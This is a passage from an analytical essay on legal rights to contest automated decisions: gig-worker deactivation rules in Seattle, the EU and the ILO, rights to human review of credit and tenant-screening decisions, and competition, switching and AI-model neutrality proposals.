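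Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. He thought that a company writing a removal policy has to balance safety against efficiency, and that the resulting policy is an opinion, probably a controversial one. His best argument was that for the first 29 months the city can fine a company for having the wrong policy but not for removing the wrong person, which makes it hard to describe the policy as a side effect of a rule about removals. The majority replied that workers have been able to sue over any violation from the start. That reply is weaker in practice than in law, since a courier who has just lost her income is badly placed to hire a lawyer. Bennett would have sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the commercial-speech test.

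Uber and Instacart then asked the court to reconsider. Seattle opposed the request in June 2026 and accused the companies of trying to turn an ordinary worker protection law into a speech case, according to Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*. The March ruling refused only a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued, and the judges said they took no position on whether the ordinance was good policy.

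### A human decision in Europe

European law has focused on who makes the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR is aimed at fully automated decisions, so whether it applies depends largely on what a company's human reviewers do. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this question in the case of drivers from Britain and Portugal who had lost their Uber accounts after the company's systems flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the human role was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had and nobody had given the drivers a hearing.

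The court ordered Uber to explain how it had reached the decisions. In a second ruling the same day, it required Uber to disclose more about other automated decisions affecting drivers, such as how the system allocates rides. These were victories for the drivers, but they brought only information, years after the drivers had lost their accounts. The larger Dutch fine of August 2026 concerned the same kind of problem, so the rulings evidently had not ended the dispute over Uber's methods.

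The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, leaves less room to argue about whether a decision was fully automated. Under Article 10, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The staff who oversee automated decisions need the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Without that protection, reviewers may approve a fraud model's decisions because they fear losing their jobs if they keep overruling it.

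Article 11 requires the platform to give written reasons no later than the day a removal takes effect, and to provide a contact person who can discuss the facts. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must send a properly reasoned reply within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. As worded, the two deadlines run from different dates, so if Farid took three days to ask for a review, the deadline for correcting a mistake could pass before the deadline for answering him.

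These rules on automated decisions protect self-employed people as well as employees, with one exception. Article 11 does not apply to "business users" as a 2019 EU regulation defines them, broadly traders who reach consumers through an online intermediary. Self-employed Uber drivers probably keep their right to a review, even though they resemble such traders, because the 2019 definition covers only "information society services" and the EU's Court of Justice classed Uber's ride service as transport in 2017. A freelance tutor on a looser marketplace might not have that right, although the 2019 regulation, as adopted, generally required platforms to give 30 days' notice before closing the tutor's account. That notice could be more useful than a review to someone who needs time to find other work.

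A directive has little effect on a private company until member states write it into their own law, and their deadline passed on December 2, 2026. Before the deadline, Parekh and Bell asked lawyers across Europe about progress and reported in *EU Platform Work Directive* that several states had not published a draft. Spain and Belgium were further ahead because they already presumed that some platform workers were employees, though Spain's rule covered only delivery. A driver in a country that has missed the deadline generally cannot sue a platform under the directive. The driver still has some protection, because national judges should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the GDPR still applies.

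### The new global treaty

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2026) called it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States voted against it and is unlikely to ratify it, according to *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers* (MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu), an analysis from a law firm that represents employers.

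Three articles deal with removals. Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers before they start that automated systems will monitor or evaluate them, and how far this affects their working conditions and access to work. Article 15 lets workers request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them, and a review "as appropriate" of suspensions, removals and unpaid money, with "appropriate human involvement". Article 17 prohibits removals on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

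How much these words protect workers depends on how governments interpret them. An "appropriate" review could mean careful reconsideration or a clerk approving the decision without examining it. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that the reviewer must be a person who can weigh the worker's account and reverse the outcome, because automatically applying the same logic to the same data would not be a review. He also reads Article 17's ban on "unlawful" removals broadly, to include removals that breach general principles such as good faith, and therefore arbitrary ones. In his view, the ban also covers a platform that leaves an account open but stops sending it work without saying so.

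De Stefano, who discloses that he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, gives the reading most favourable to workers, and employers will surely offer a different one. MacDonald and colleagues report that the provisions on automated management were heavily contested and say it is hard to know how countries will implement them. The record will be of little help in interpreting Articles 15 and 17, because the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled them in private. The conference also ran out of time to finish a companion document with more detailed guidance.

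Article 15 of the convention applies to decisions that an automated system has "generated", while the EU directive covers decisions that a system has "taken or supported". A platform that has an employee sign off on each removal could therefore argue that Article 15 does not apply because the employee generated the decision. The Amsterdam judges rejected a similar argument, but a court elsewhere might accept it.

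### Who keeps working while the review runs?

A two-week review is of limited use to someone who cannot pay the rent in the meantime. The older American cases and the newer platform rules differ a good deal on timing.

| Rule | What happens before removal | Does the person keep access during the review? |
|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Full hearing | Yes |
| *Mathews v. Eldridge* | Chance to respond in writing | No, but back pay for those who win |
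| *Memphis Light v. Craft* | Meeting with an employee who can correct the bill | Yes, until the meeting |
| Seattle, ordinary cases | Investigation and 14 days' notice | For those 14 days |
| Seattle, alleged egregious misconduct | Nothing | No |
| Amsterdam rulings | Nothing | No, the drivers got explanations later |
| EU directive | Human decision | No guarantee |
| ILO Convention 193 | General information about automated systems | No guarantee |

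Seattle comes closest to the *Goldberg* rule, partly because two deadlines happen to coincide. A courier can challenge her removal as soon as she gets notice, and the company normally has 14 days to respond. If she objects on the first day, she should get an answer at about the time she would lose access. If she first takes a week to gather evidence, she could be without work for the second half of the review.

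The newer rules in the table also protect only people who work through platforms, not passengers, borrowers or tenants. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* makes a related point about ordinary employees, arguing that the problem was urgent enough in platform work to justify rules for that sector, but that this does not mean the risks exist only there.

Should a platform let people stay until the review is over? Suppose Calder's dispatcher flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and 10% of the flags are wrong. A review takes 14 days, and a driver earns $150 a day. If the dispatcher removes all the flagged drivers immediately, the 100 innocent drivers lose a total of $210,000 (100 × 14 × $150).

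If everyone stays on during the review, the innocent drivers lose nothing, but the 900 who committed fraud drive for another 14 days each, or 12,600 days in total. Dividing $210,000 by 12,600 gives about $16.67 per day. It is therefore better to keep everyone on if each guilty driver's expected harm is below $16.67 per day, and to remove them all immediately if it is higher.

More generally, with a share *e* of wrong flags, the break-even harm is

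daily earnings × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

The length of the review doesn't affect which policy is better, because a longer review increases innocent drivers' losses and guilty drivers' cheating in the same proportion. Faster reviews still reduce the damage under either policy. The break-even point depends heavily on the error rate, falling to about $3 a day if 2% of flags are wrong and rising to about $64 if 30% are. A company that doesn't know its error rate can't tell which policy is better, so it has good reason to estimate the rate by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of flags.

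The $210,000 figure overstates the loss to the city as a whole, because another driver would pick up most of the rides that an innocent driver misses. But a driver who misses a car payment may lose much more than two weeks' earnings, just as the Eldridges lost their home. The calculation also treats every flag alike, although the dispatcher could let the drivers whose flags look weakest keep working and suspend the others.

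Even so, $16.67 is a useful benchmark for particular accusations. A driver who adds $2 to each of ten fares a day does $20 of harm, slightly more than the break-even amount. But the dispatcher could withhold the disputed part of each fare until the review ended, which would cut the harm to almost nothing and let Farid keep driving. By contrast, if a serious assault does the equivalent of $1 million of harm, a daily risk of one in 60,000 reaches the break-even point, and a driver whom a passenger has credibly accused of assault is probably more dangerous than that. Seattle's exception for egregious misconduct makes sense for that driver, but it looks too broad in also covering fraud.

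Back pay could also change how companies behave. Workers in Seattle are entitled to reinstatement and pay for missed work if the company cannot justify removing them, according to *deactivation resources*, a guide from the local workers' group Fair Work Center. If Calder had this rule and drivers used it, the dispatcher would have to pay the $210,000, giving it an incentive to make fewer mistakes and correct them sooner. Passengers would still need protection from drivers whom the dispatcher kept on to save money.

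Gwen's problem is harder to settle with money because she has six dialysis sessions in 14 days, and a later refund would not make up for missing them. The Crafts' remedy suits her much better. Before it stopped sending cars, the dispatcher would have to let her talk to someone who could fix the account.

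## A right to have a human decide on credit and housing

A meeting like the one the Crafts won lets people dispute a decision that a company has made or is about to make. Supporters of a right to a human decision also want people to be able to refuse a machine's judgement and take their case to someone with the authority to decide it. The idea has advanced furthest in lending, and less far in renting. In both, a score can determine the outcome of an application before anyone reads it.

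Farid might need this right soon after the dispatcher removes him, when his income stops and he applies for a loan to cover the rent. The lender's credit model includes his income but has no way to take the roadworks into account.

### Three forms of the right

According to *The right to human decision*, governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of the right, including those of China, Canada and Uruguay, as well as the African Union. *From digital rights to international human rights*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, discusses it as a possible new human right, though lawyers dispute whether digital rights of this kind can become human rights.

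The right comes in three forms. Human review lets a loan applicant ask a person to reconsider after the model refuses the loan. A human alternative lets the applicant ask for a loan officer before the lender scores them. A ban on machine decisions would stop the lender from deciding any application by algorithm.

Review usually costs lenders the least, because most applicants never ask for it. But the reviewer starts with a refusal on file, and Farid has to argue against it. He can avoid that by opting out in advance, if he knows about the model in time. Under a ban, he doesn't have to do anything, but he also loses a choice he might want, such as an instant answer at midnight.

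### Credit in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR combines these forms. It bans important decisions that a machine makes alone. *Den registreredes rettigheder ved fuldautomatiserede afgørelser efter GDPR artikel 22* (Sønderborg and Bredkjær, 2026) lists three exceptions to the ban: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still offer human review, so most borrowers have a right to review rather than the protection of a ban.

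Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, so a lender that relies on the consent exception should have another way to handle people who refuse, which comes close to an opt-out. The contract exception doesn't create this need for an alternative. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would widen the contract exception to cover decisions that a human could have made instead.

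Article 22 would do little for borrowers if a credit bureau could say that it only calculates scores, while the bank said that its own staff make the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem on December 7, 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had turned down an applicant after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company described its method in general terms and kept the weights secret.

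The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, since the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the bureau would owe no explanation if its score did not count as a decision. The ruling leaves unclear how strongly a lender must draw on the score. A bank that treats it as one factor among several, and sometimes lends to people with poor scores, may still fall outside Article 22.

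The second ruling, on February 27, 2025, concerned what a credit bureau has to explain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court said she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the bureau claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

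The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from November 20, 2026, gives borrowers a more specific right. They can ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee signs off on the score. They can demand a clear explanation, respond to it, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. This is again a right to human review, and it does not let Farid insist on a loan officer from the start. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but excludes mortgages.

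### What American lenders have to say

Federal law in the United States entitles refused applicants to reasons but not to a human decision in any of the three forms. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific main reasons or says how to get them. Telling applicants that they fell short of a qualifying score is not specific enough.

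A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the refusal was based on a report from a credit bureau or a similar company. The notice must name that company, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. The notice must also state that the company did not make the decision and cannot explain it. Since the SCHUFA ruling, EU law may treat such a company as the decision-maker.

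These notices work well for someone whose file contains another person's unpaid bill. They help Farid much less because his file is accurate. The lender can truthfully cite his lack of income this month as its reason, and federal law does not require anyone to listen to his explanation for it.

### Tenant screening

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers most tenant screening. A landlord or managing agent sends an applicant's details to a screening company, which collects credit history and searches court records for evictions and, often, criminal cases. Some companies return only these records, while others add a score or a recommendation to accept or decline, and a busy agent may read only that.

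Mary Louis and other tenants claimed that SafeRent's scoring ignored housing vouchers and disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in breach of the Fair Housing Act. Correcting mistakes in Louis's file would not have helped her, because her complaint was about what the score left out.

SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, which was essentially SCHUFA's defence, but it remained a defendant. Bedayn reported that SafeRent agreed in the settlement to stop showing its score to landlords in certain cases, including when an applicant uses a housing voucher. If it develops a new score, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it first. Of the three forms, the settlement is closest to a ban on machine decisions, although it affects only one company and landlords can still refuse people for other reasons.

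Renters also have less time than borrowers to contest a refusal. A lender that takes a month to correct a mistaken refusal can usually still make the loan. A flat may go to another applicant the same afternoon, so somebody else can be living there by the time the rejected applicant wins a review. Human review after a refusal therefore suits credit better than housing. A rental applicant needs either a person to read the application before the decision or a landlord who has to hold the flat during the review.

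### California and Colorado from January 2027

Two American states will soon require businesses to do more than give notice. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares their rules, which both cover lending and housing and bind businesses from January 1, 2027.

California's regulations come closest to a human alternative. Before using automated technology for a significant decision, a business must tell people how it works, how to opt out and what will happen to their application if they do. But the business can avoid offering the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. A large landlord could therefore choose the appeal, which is weaker for tenants. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the law firm MS Law Group says the business has 15 business days to stop, and that is a long time in a tight rental market.

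The rules also apply only when the technology replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a business if a person who understands the output considers it along with other relevant information and can change the result. Applicants in that situation still get the human decision that the opt-out was meant to provide. Most small landlords are exempt because the rules cover only businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

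Borrowers face a bigger gap because California's underlying privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the federal financial-privacy law, as well as many uses of credit reports that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already regulates. Mainstream lenders and screening companies mostly use this kind of information. A Californian in Louis's position might find that the new opt-out does not cover the score that led to her rejection.

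Colorado lets applicants ask for human review under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. It replaced a much broader AI law that the state passed in 2024 but repealed before it took effect. A company must notify people that it uses automated technology to influence important decisions. If a decision goes against an applicant, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision.

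The act requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not to default to the system's output. Louis's managing agent, which said it could not override the screening, would not have met these requirements. But a company must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the applicant has a right to correct the facts used to produce a score or prediction, but not the score or prediction itself. The act does not cover uses of the technology for fraud prevention, so someone flagged by a fraud model may get no review under it.

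Lenders can send their usual federal notice in place of Colorado's if it contains everything the state requires, but this does not remove their duty to offer a review. Some organisations are exempt to the extent that they comply with other laws, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

An applicant who gets no review cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation first. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay enforcement further. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a federal court ordered the attorney general not to begin enforcement until 14 days after it ruled on xAI's expected request to block the law, and the order also covered any replacement passed in the same session.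 On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the compliance deadline.

Colorado's older privacy act also lets people opt out of profiling in decisions about lending, housing and other essential services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A company must honour the request if the decision is fully automated or a human only reviews the output, but it may refuse if a human was more closely involved. Like California's statute, the privacy act has exemptions for federally regulated finance. The 2026 act does not specify how the two sets of rights interact.

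| Law | Form of the right | Loans | Tenancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Ban with exceptions, then human review | Yes, including some credit scores | Yes, if a machine effectively decides |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Human review | Most up to €100,000, except mortgages | No |
| US federal notice laws | None | Reasons and correction of errors | Correction of errors in reports |
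| California regulations | Opt-out, or human review if the business prefers | Few mainstream lenders | Larger landlords, with gaps for screening reports |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Human review, if commercially reasonable | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado's privacy act | Opt-out, unless a human was closely involved | Few mainstream lenders | Yes, with exemptions |

### Opting out without disadvantage

The White House blueprint of October 2022, the most generous American version of the right, never became law. It said that people could opt out of an automated system where they could reasonably expect an alternative, and that they "will not be disadvantaged for that choice". The human route should be easy to find and no more burdensome than the automated one. If time was critical, a person should be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurred. Organisations should publish how long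 people waited and what happened to their requests.

The blueprint was guidance that Congress did not enact, so it gave nobody a claim against a lender or landlord. It is now on an archived Biden administration website. California's new rules keep a little of what the blueprint promised, because they require businesses to tell people that retaliation for opting out is prohibited.

Protecting people who opt out from disadvantage is harder than banning retaliation against them. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender whose model would refuse 200 of them. Fifty opt out, mostly because they expect a bad score. The model would have refused 40 of those 50 (80%), compared with 160 of the other 950 (about 17%). A loan officer who knows this has a reason to distrust anyone who asks for a human decision, including the ten good applicants who opted out only because they dislike algorithms.

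A rule could forbid the officer to hold the request against applicants, but it would be difficult to enforce, since she could always find another reason to turn them down. The problem would shrink if more people with good scores opted out, but they are unlikely to if it means waiting a week for an answer they could have had in a minute. Human review avoids this problem because everyone goes through the same model first.

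### Huq's right to a better decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers and rejects each of the main justifications for it. Cary Coglianese, another legal scholar, gives a sympathetic account of Huq's argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024).

Huq compares machines with the people who would replace them. Algorithms can be opaque, but so can loan officers, and officials make many important decisions without giving reasons. Algorithms can be biased, often because they learned from biased human decisions, but a programmer can at least try to correct the bias mathematically. If a machine makes mistakes, Huq thinks the person affected is owed a better machine. Sending the case to a human might produce a worse decision, and a permanent right to a human decision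 could discourage agencies from improving their systems.

Huq also argues that dignity may be a reason to prefer a machine. A welfare claimant who appears before an overworked official has to reveal her troubles to a powerful stranger, who may judge her in a few minutes or simply dislike her. She might find a machine less humiliating. Huq suspects that people want a human to decide partly because they are used to it, and that their children may not share this preference.

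In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it odd that lawmakers are most eager to require a human where the stakes are highest. She sees significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and finance.

This argument is strong against any general preference for people over machines. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of good borrowers and loan officers wrongly refuse 10%, a borrower who knows nothing else about her case should choose the model. But most people know more than that about their case. Louis knew that she had paid her rent for 16 years and that the score did not account for her voucher. She could learn little from an average error rate about whether her refusal was a mistake.

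Huq was also writing about governments, which answer to voters and courts for the quality of their decisions. Private companies need another incentive to build better decision systems. Lenders have one because they lose interest income when they turn away borrowers who would have repaid. A landlord with 20 applicants for one flat loses almost nothing by refusing a good tenant, since another of the applicants is probably just as good. Screening companies sell to landlords, so they have little commercial incentive to fix mistakes that hurt only the people refused. In Louis's case, her lawyers had to create that incentive by suing. A right to a better decision would need a regulator to test the scores, or tenants will continue to be harmed by the errors.

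### A person can also say no

Even a careful human decision may leave the applicant without a loan or a home. Farid's loan officer could believe his account of the roadworks and still conclude that a man with no income can't repay. In the EU, she could correct errors in the assessment but might still have to refuse him, because the Consumer Credit Directive allows lenders to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations.

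A landlord has more discretion, which can help or hurt an applicant. One person might have accepted Louis after reading her references, while another might have rejected her on seeing the word "voucher". Having a human decide gives an applicant a second chance at approval, but how often that chance succeeds depends on the quality of human review. Who decides matters much less where the law guarantees the resource itself, as it does for basic bank accounts in Europe.

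### Who made the decision?

Most lending and letting decisions now involve both a score and a person, so a right to a human decision needs some way to tell whether the person really decided. The White House blueprint describes a patient who could not get pain relief because hospital software confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she found out what had happened, the doctors were afraid to override the system, although a form would have recorded the decision as a human one.

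The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on August 11 and must adopt a final version by January 1. Under a revised draft of October 6, the law would presume that a score materially influenced a decision if the score concerned the applicant, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. The company could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that someone had independently examined substantial information.

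Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft confuses correlation with causation. In his account, when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate model, the company still has to prove that the model didn't influence her. He says this punishes accuracy and weakens the incentive to employ reviewers.

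Agreement between a reviewer and a model does little to prove that the reviewer is deferring to the model. If a model and a competent loan officer are each right 90% of the time about whether to lend, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of cases without either influencing the other (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But the company should bear the burden of proof, because a refused applicant can't know what the reviewer was thinking, and the company can at least produce its file. It could also have reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the score, which would provide much better evidence than either side has now.

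The two sides also disagree about how much the review should involve. The law firm Seyfarth says the August draft would turn the review into a staffed and documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible. Crenshaw objects that the revised version still demands more than the statute does. The privacy group EPIC, by contrast, said at the state's October 26 hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

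### Dignity, contestability and individual circumstances

Defenders of the right have three main replies to Huq, and they aren't equally good.

The reply based on dignity is that some decisions affect a person's life so much that another person should take responsibility for them. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) therefore argues that humans should have the final say, or at least a power of review, over matters such as credit approval and access to essential services. Huq's example of the humiliated welfare claimant is a fair objection to making everyone face an official, but a weaker objection to offering a choice. Anyone who feels insulted by a score could ask for a person, while those who find the machine less humiliating could stay with it. Dignity therefore seems to support a right to opt out or have a decision reviewed, and to count somewhat against a ban on automated decisions.

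A stronger reply is that people need to be able to contest a decision, even if the first decision-maker was good. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied 65 submissions on AI ethics principles that the Australian government had proposed. The contributors disagreed about what contestability was but agreed that it should protect individuals, and they generally expected it to use the same processes as challenges to human decisions. Most of the submissions came from academics and the private sector, so they are weak evidence of what people refused credit or housing want.

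Lyons and colleagues also discuss the difference between an explanation and an appeal, which matters for the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. An explanation can tell a person what to change to get a different result next time, such as paying off a card. Such advice assumes the refusal was correct. An appeal is for someone who says the refusal was wrong because the data were faulty or incomplete. Telling Louis that she would have passed with fewer debts gives her something to work on for the next few years, but no way to argue that the debts were a poor guide to whether she would pay the rent.

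In principle a machine could hear that appeal too, and Huq would presumably want one that could. A language model can already read a landlord's reference. But the company's system would then be judging a complaint about itself, and the applicant would still want somebody outside it to check the answer. For now the obvious choice is a person, though a separate, well-tested model might eventually do the job.

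The third reply is that a score judges people with similar records, while the applicant wants a judgement about herself. Human lenders generalise too, so the difference is one of degree, but a person can notice a relevant fact that the form left out. Huq's side partly accepts this, since The Regulatory Review lists unique circumstances among the exceptions to the machines' advantage.

The exception is narrower than it appears. Louis's voucher was not unusual, and once enough applicants have one, the better solution is to add vouchers to the model, which would help everyone who never thinks to appeal. Farid's roadworks are much closer to a one-off. A loan officer could look at the map, call the dispatcher and perhaps lend him a month's rent based on his chances of getting the account back. She would need time to make the call and her employer's permission to act on what she heard.

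## Competition and the freedom to switch provider

It matters less that a loan officer has no time to call the dispatcher if Farid can apply to another lender the same afternoon. People who put competition first think a rival provider is the best fallback, so they would base exit rights on the ability to switch. They think the law should make switching easy, keep markets open to newcomers, and mostly let companies choose their own customers.

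The freedom to switch provider has some advantages over a carrier's duty to serve. Gwen could find another taxi firm willing to take her without having to prove that the dispatcher was wrong about her fares. No judge would have to decide what counts as a reasonable refusal, and she could have a car within the hour. A company that wrongly turned people away would also lose their business to its rivals.

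Computing power is a good test of the idea because data and software are easier to move than a home, and several companies sell similar services.

### Leaving with your data

Under Article 20 of the GDPR, people in the EU can take the personal data they gave one company to another. Regulators read this to include records of how someone used a service, but not conclusions the company drew about them. Gwen could therefore take her ride history, but not her fraud score. The Platform Work Directive lets workers take more, including their ratings and reviews, so Farid could show his to a taxi firm. Neither law requires the new company to accept them.

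Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a cloud provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if that isn't technically feasible. From January 12, 2027, it can't charge for the switch.

The Act protects anyone with a contract for the service, including individuals, though its timetable mainly suits businesses moving large systems. The switching process starts when the customer decides to leave, so the Act would have done little for Railway or Noah when Google suspended their accounts.

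Montana passed the first state "right to compute" law in 2025, and legislators elsewhere have proposed others. Such a right sounds closer to what Noah needed, but Montana's law protects individuals and businesses only from the government. The government may restrict their lawful use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It does not stop Google from banning people. A cloud company might even cite such a law against a state rule that forced it to serve people, arguing that the rule restricts how it uses its own computers.

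The right to switch provider is more useful to someone who runs a model at home. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy and use it without an account. No company can then cut that person off remotely, so the copy is close to an unconditional fallback. However, the best closed models are usually more capable, good hardware is expensive, and some developers attach licence conditions.

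### The case for neutral AI models

Most companies that build AI applications rent a model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These developers also sell their own applications, so they can weaken a competitor that rents their model by charging it more, slowing its service or cutting it off. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) raise this concern in *AI Neutrality*, a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator.

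Their main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors.

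In a second case, in January 2026, Anthropic reportedly restricted the AI company xAI's use of Claude through another coding tool, Cursor. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was itself a customer of Anthropic. Ramzanali and Rajan also cite a US Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to supply its partner, an AI developer.

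They want Congress to ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers, in wording adapted from the law on telephone companies. Their sample bill covers prices, speed, reliability and access to new versions of a model. It would also stop a developer from:

- favouring its affiliates when computing power is scarce
- charging customers for switching models or using several at once
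- using a customer's confidential business information to compete with it

Developers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. Exceptions would cover foreign adversaries, sanctions, fraud and security.

The proposal imposes something like a carrier's duty on the companies that supply models so that the companies buying them can compete. Ramzanali and Rajan say it would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but that is less certain than they suggest. Anthropic could argue that a company about to join its main rival is not in the same situation as its other customers, and the bill doesn't settle the point.

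Individuals would gain mostly indirectly, through a wider choice of applications. A lone developer who pays for a model might count as a customer, but would have to show that the company treated similar customers better. A company that bans everyone flagged by a faulty fraud detector is arguably treating them all alike. People suspected of fraud are also the most likely to need a clear fraud exception, but the bill's is badly drafted. Read literally, it means only that the bill doesn't require developers to protect against fraud. It was presumably meant to let developers refuse service to prevent fraud.

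### Is it too early to regulate?

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a think tank, argues that regulators should wait for the AI market to settle. Its paper *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* is about the EU's Digital Markets Act and does not discuss the Vanderbilt bill, but its objections apply to both. A social network is hard to leave because it becomes more useful as more people join, whereas someone using an AI model gains little directly from its other users. ICLE also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have grown as they did if the old technology giants could simply have extended their dominance into AI. Regulators who intervene too early may misjudge who has power and discourage companies from experimenting.

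The market shares that Ramzanali and Rajan report give some support to each side. Anthropic had 40% of spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the shares, which here gives at least 2,834. The 2023 US merger guidelines treated anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. But OpenAI, which had about half the market at the end of 2023, lost its lead within two years.

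Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can still do damage, because a start-up may not survive the months in which one developer is ahead. Windsurf's experience partly supports their argument. It survived and later offered more than 20 models, including Claude, but by then OpenAI's purchase had fallen through and another company had bought it. Competition that takes two years to correct the market does little to help a customer who has to find a new supplier in five days.

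ICLE accepts that waiting too long could also let new gatekeepers become entrenched. Europe is waiting for now, as the European Commission decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*). The evidence for a full neutrality rule is still rather thin, consisting of a few incidents and a good account of the companies' incentives. A minimum notice period would be a less burdensome first step, and would have dealt with the worst part of Windsurf's problem whatever the reason for the cut-off.

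### Amazon and Perplexity

Personal AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, could make switching much easier. An agent could ask both of Calder's taxi firms for a price, fill in their forms and move Gwen's saved addresses while she got ready for dialysis. But agents often have to work inside accounts on other companies' platforms, and those companies may not want them there.

The leading dispute is between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, has a built-in assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon, which has its own AI agents, told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site and sued in November 2025 under federal and California computer-hacking laws. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*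 (2026). In March 2026 a judge barred the assistant from Amazon's systems.

The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) explained that Comet runs on the user's own computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions back, so the user accesses Amazon and the assistant is only a tool. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). It left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

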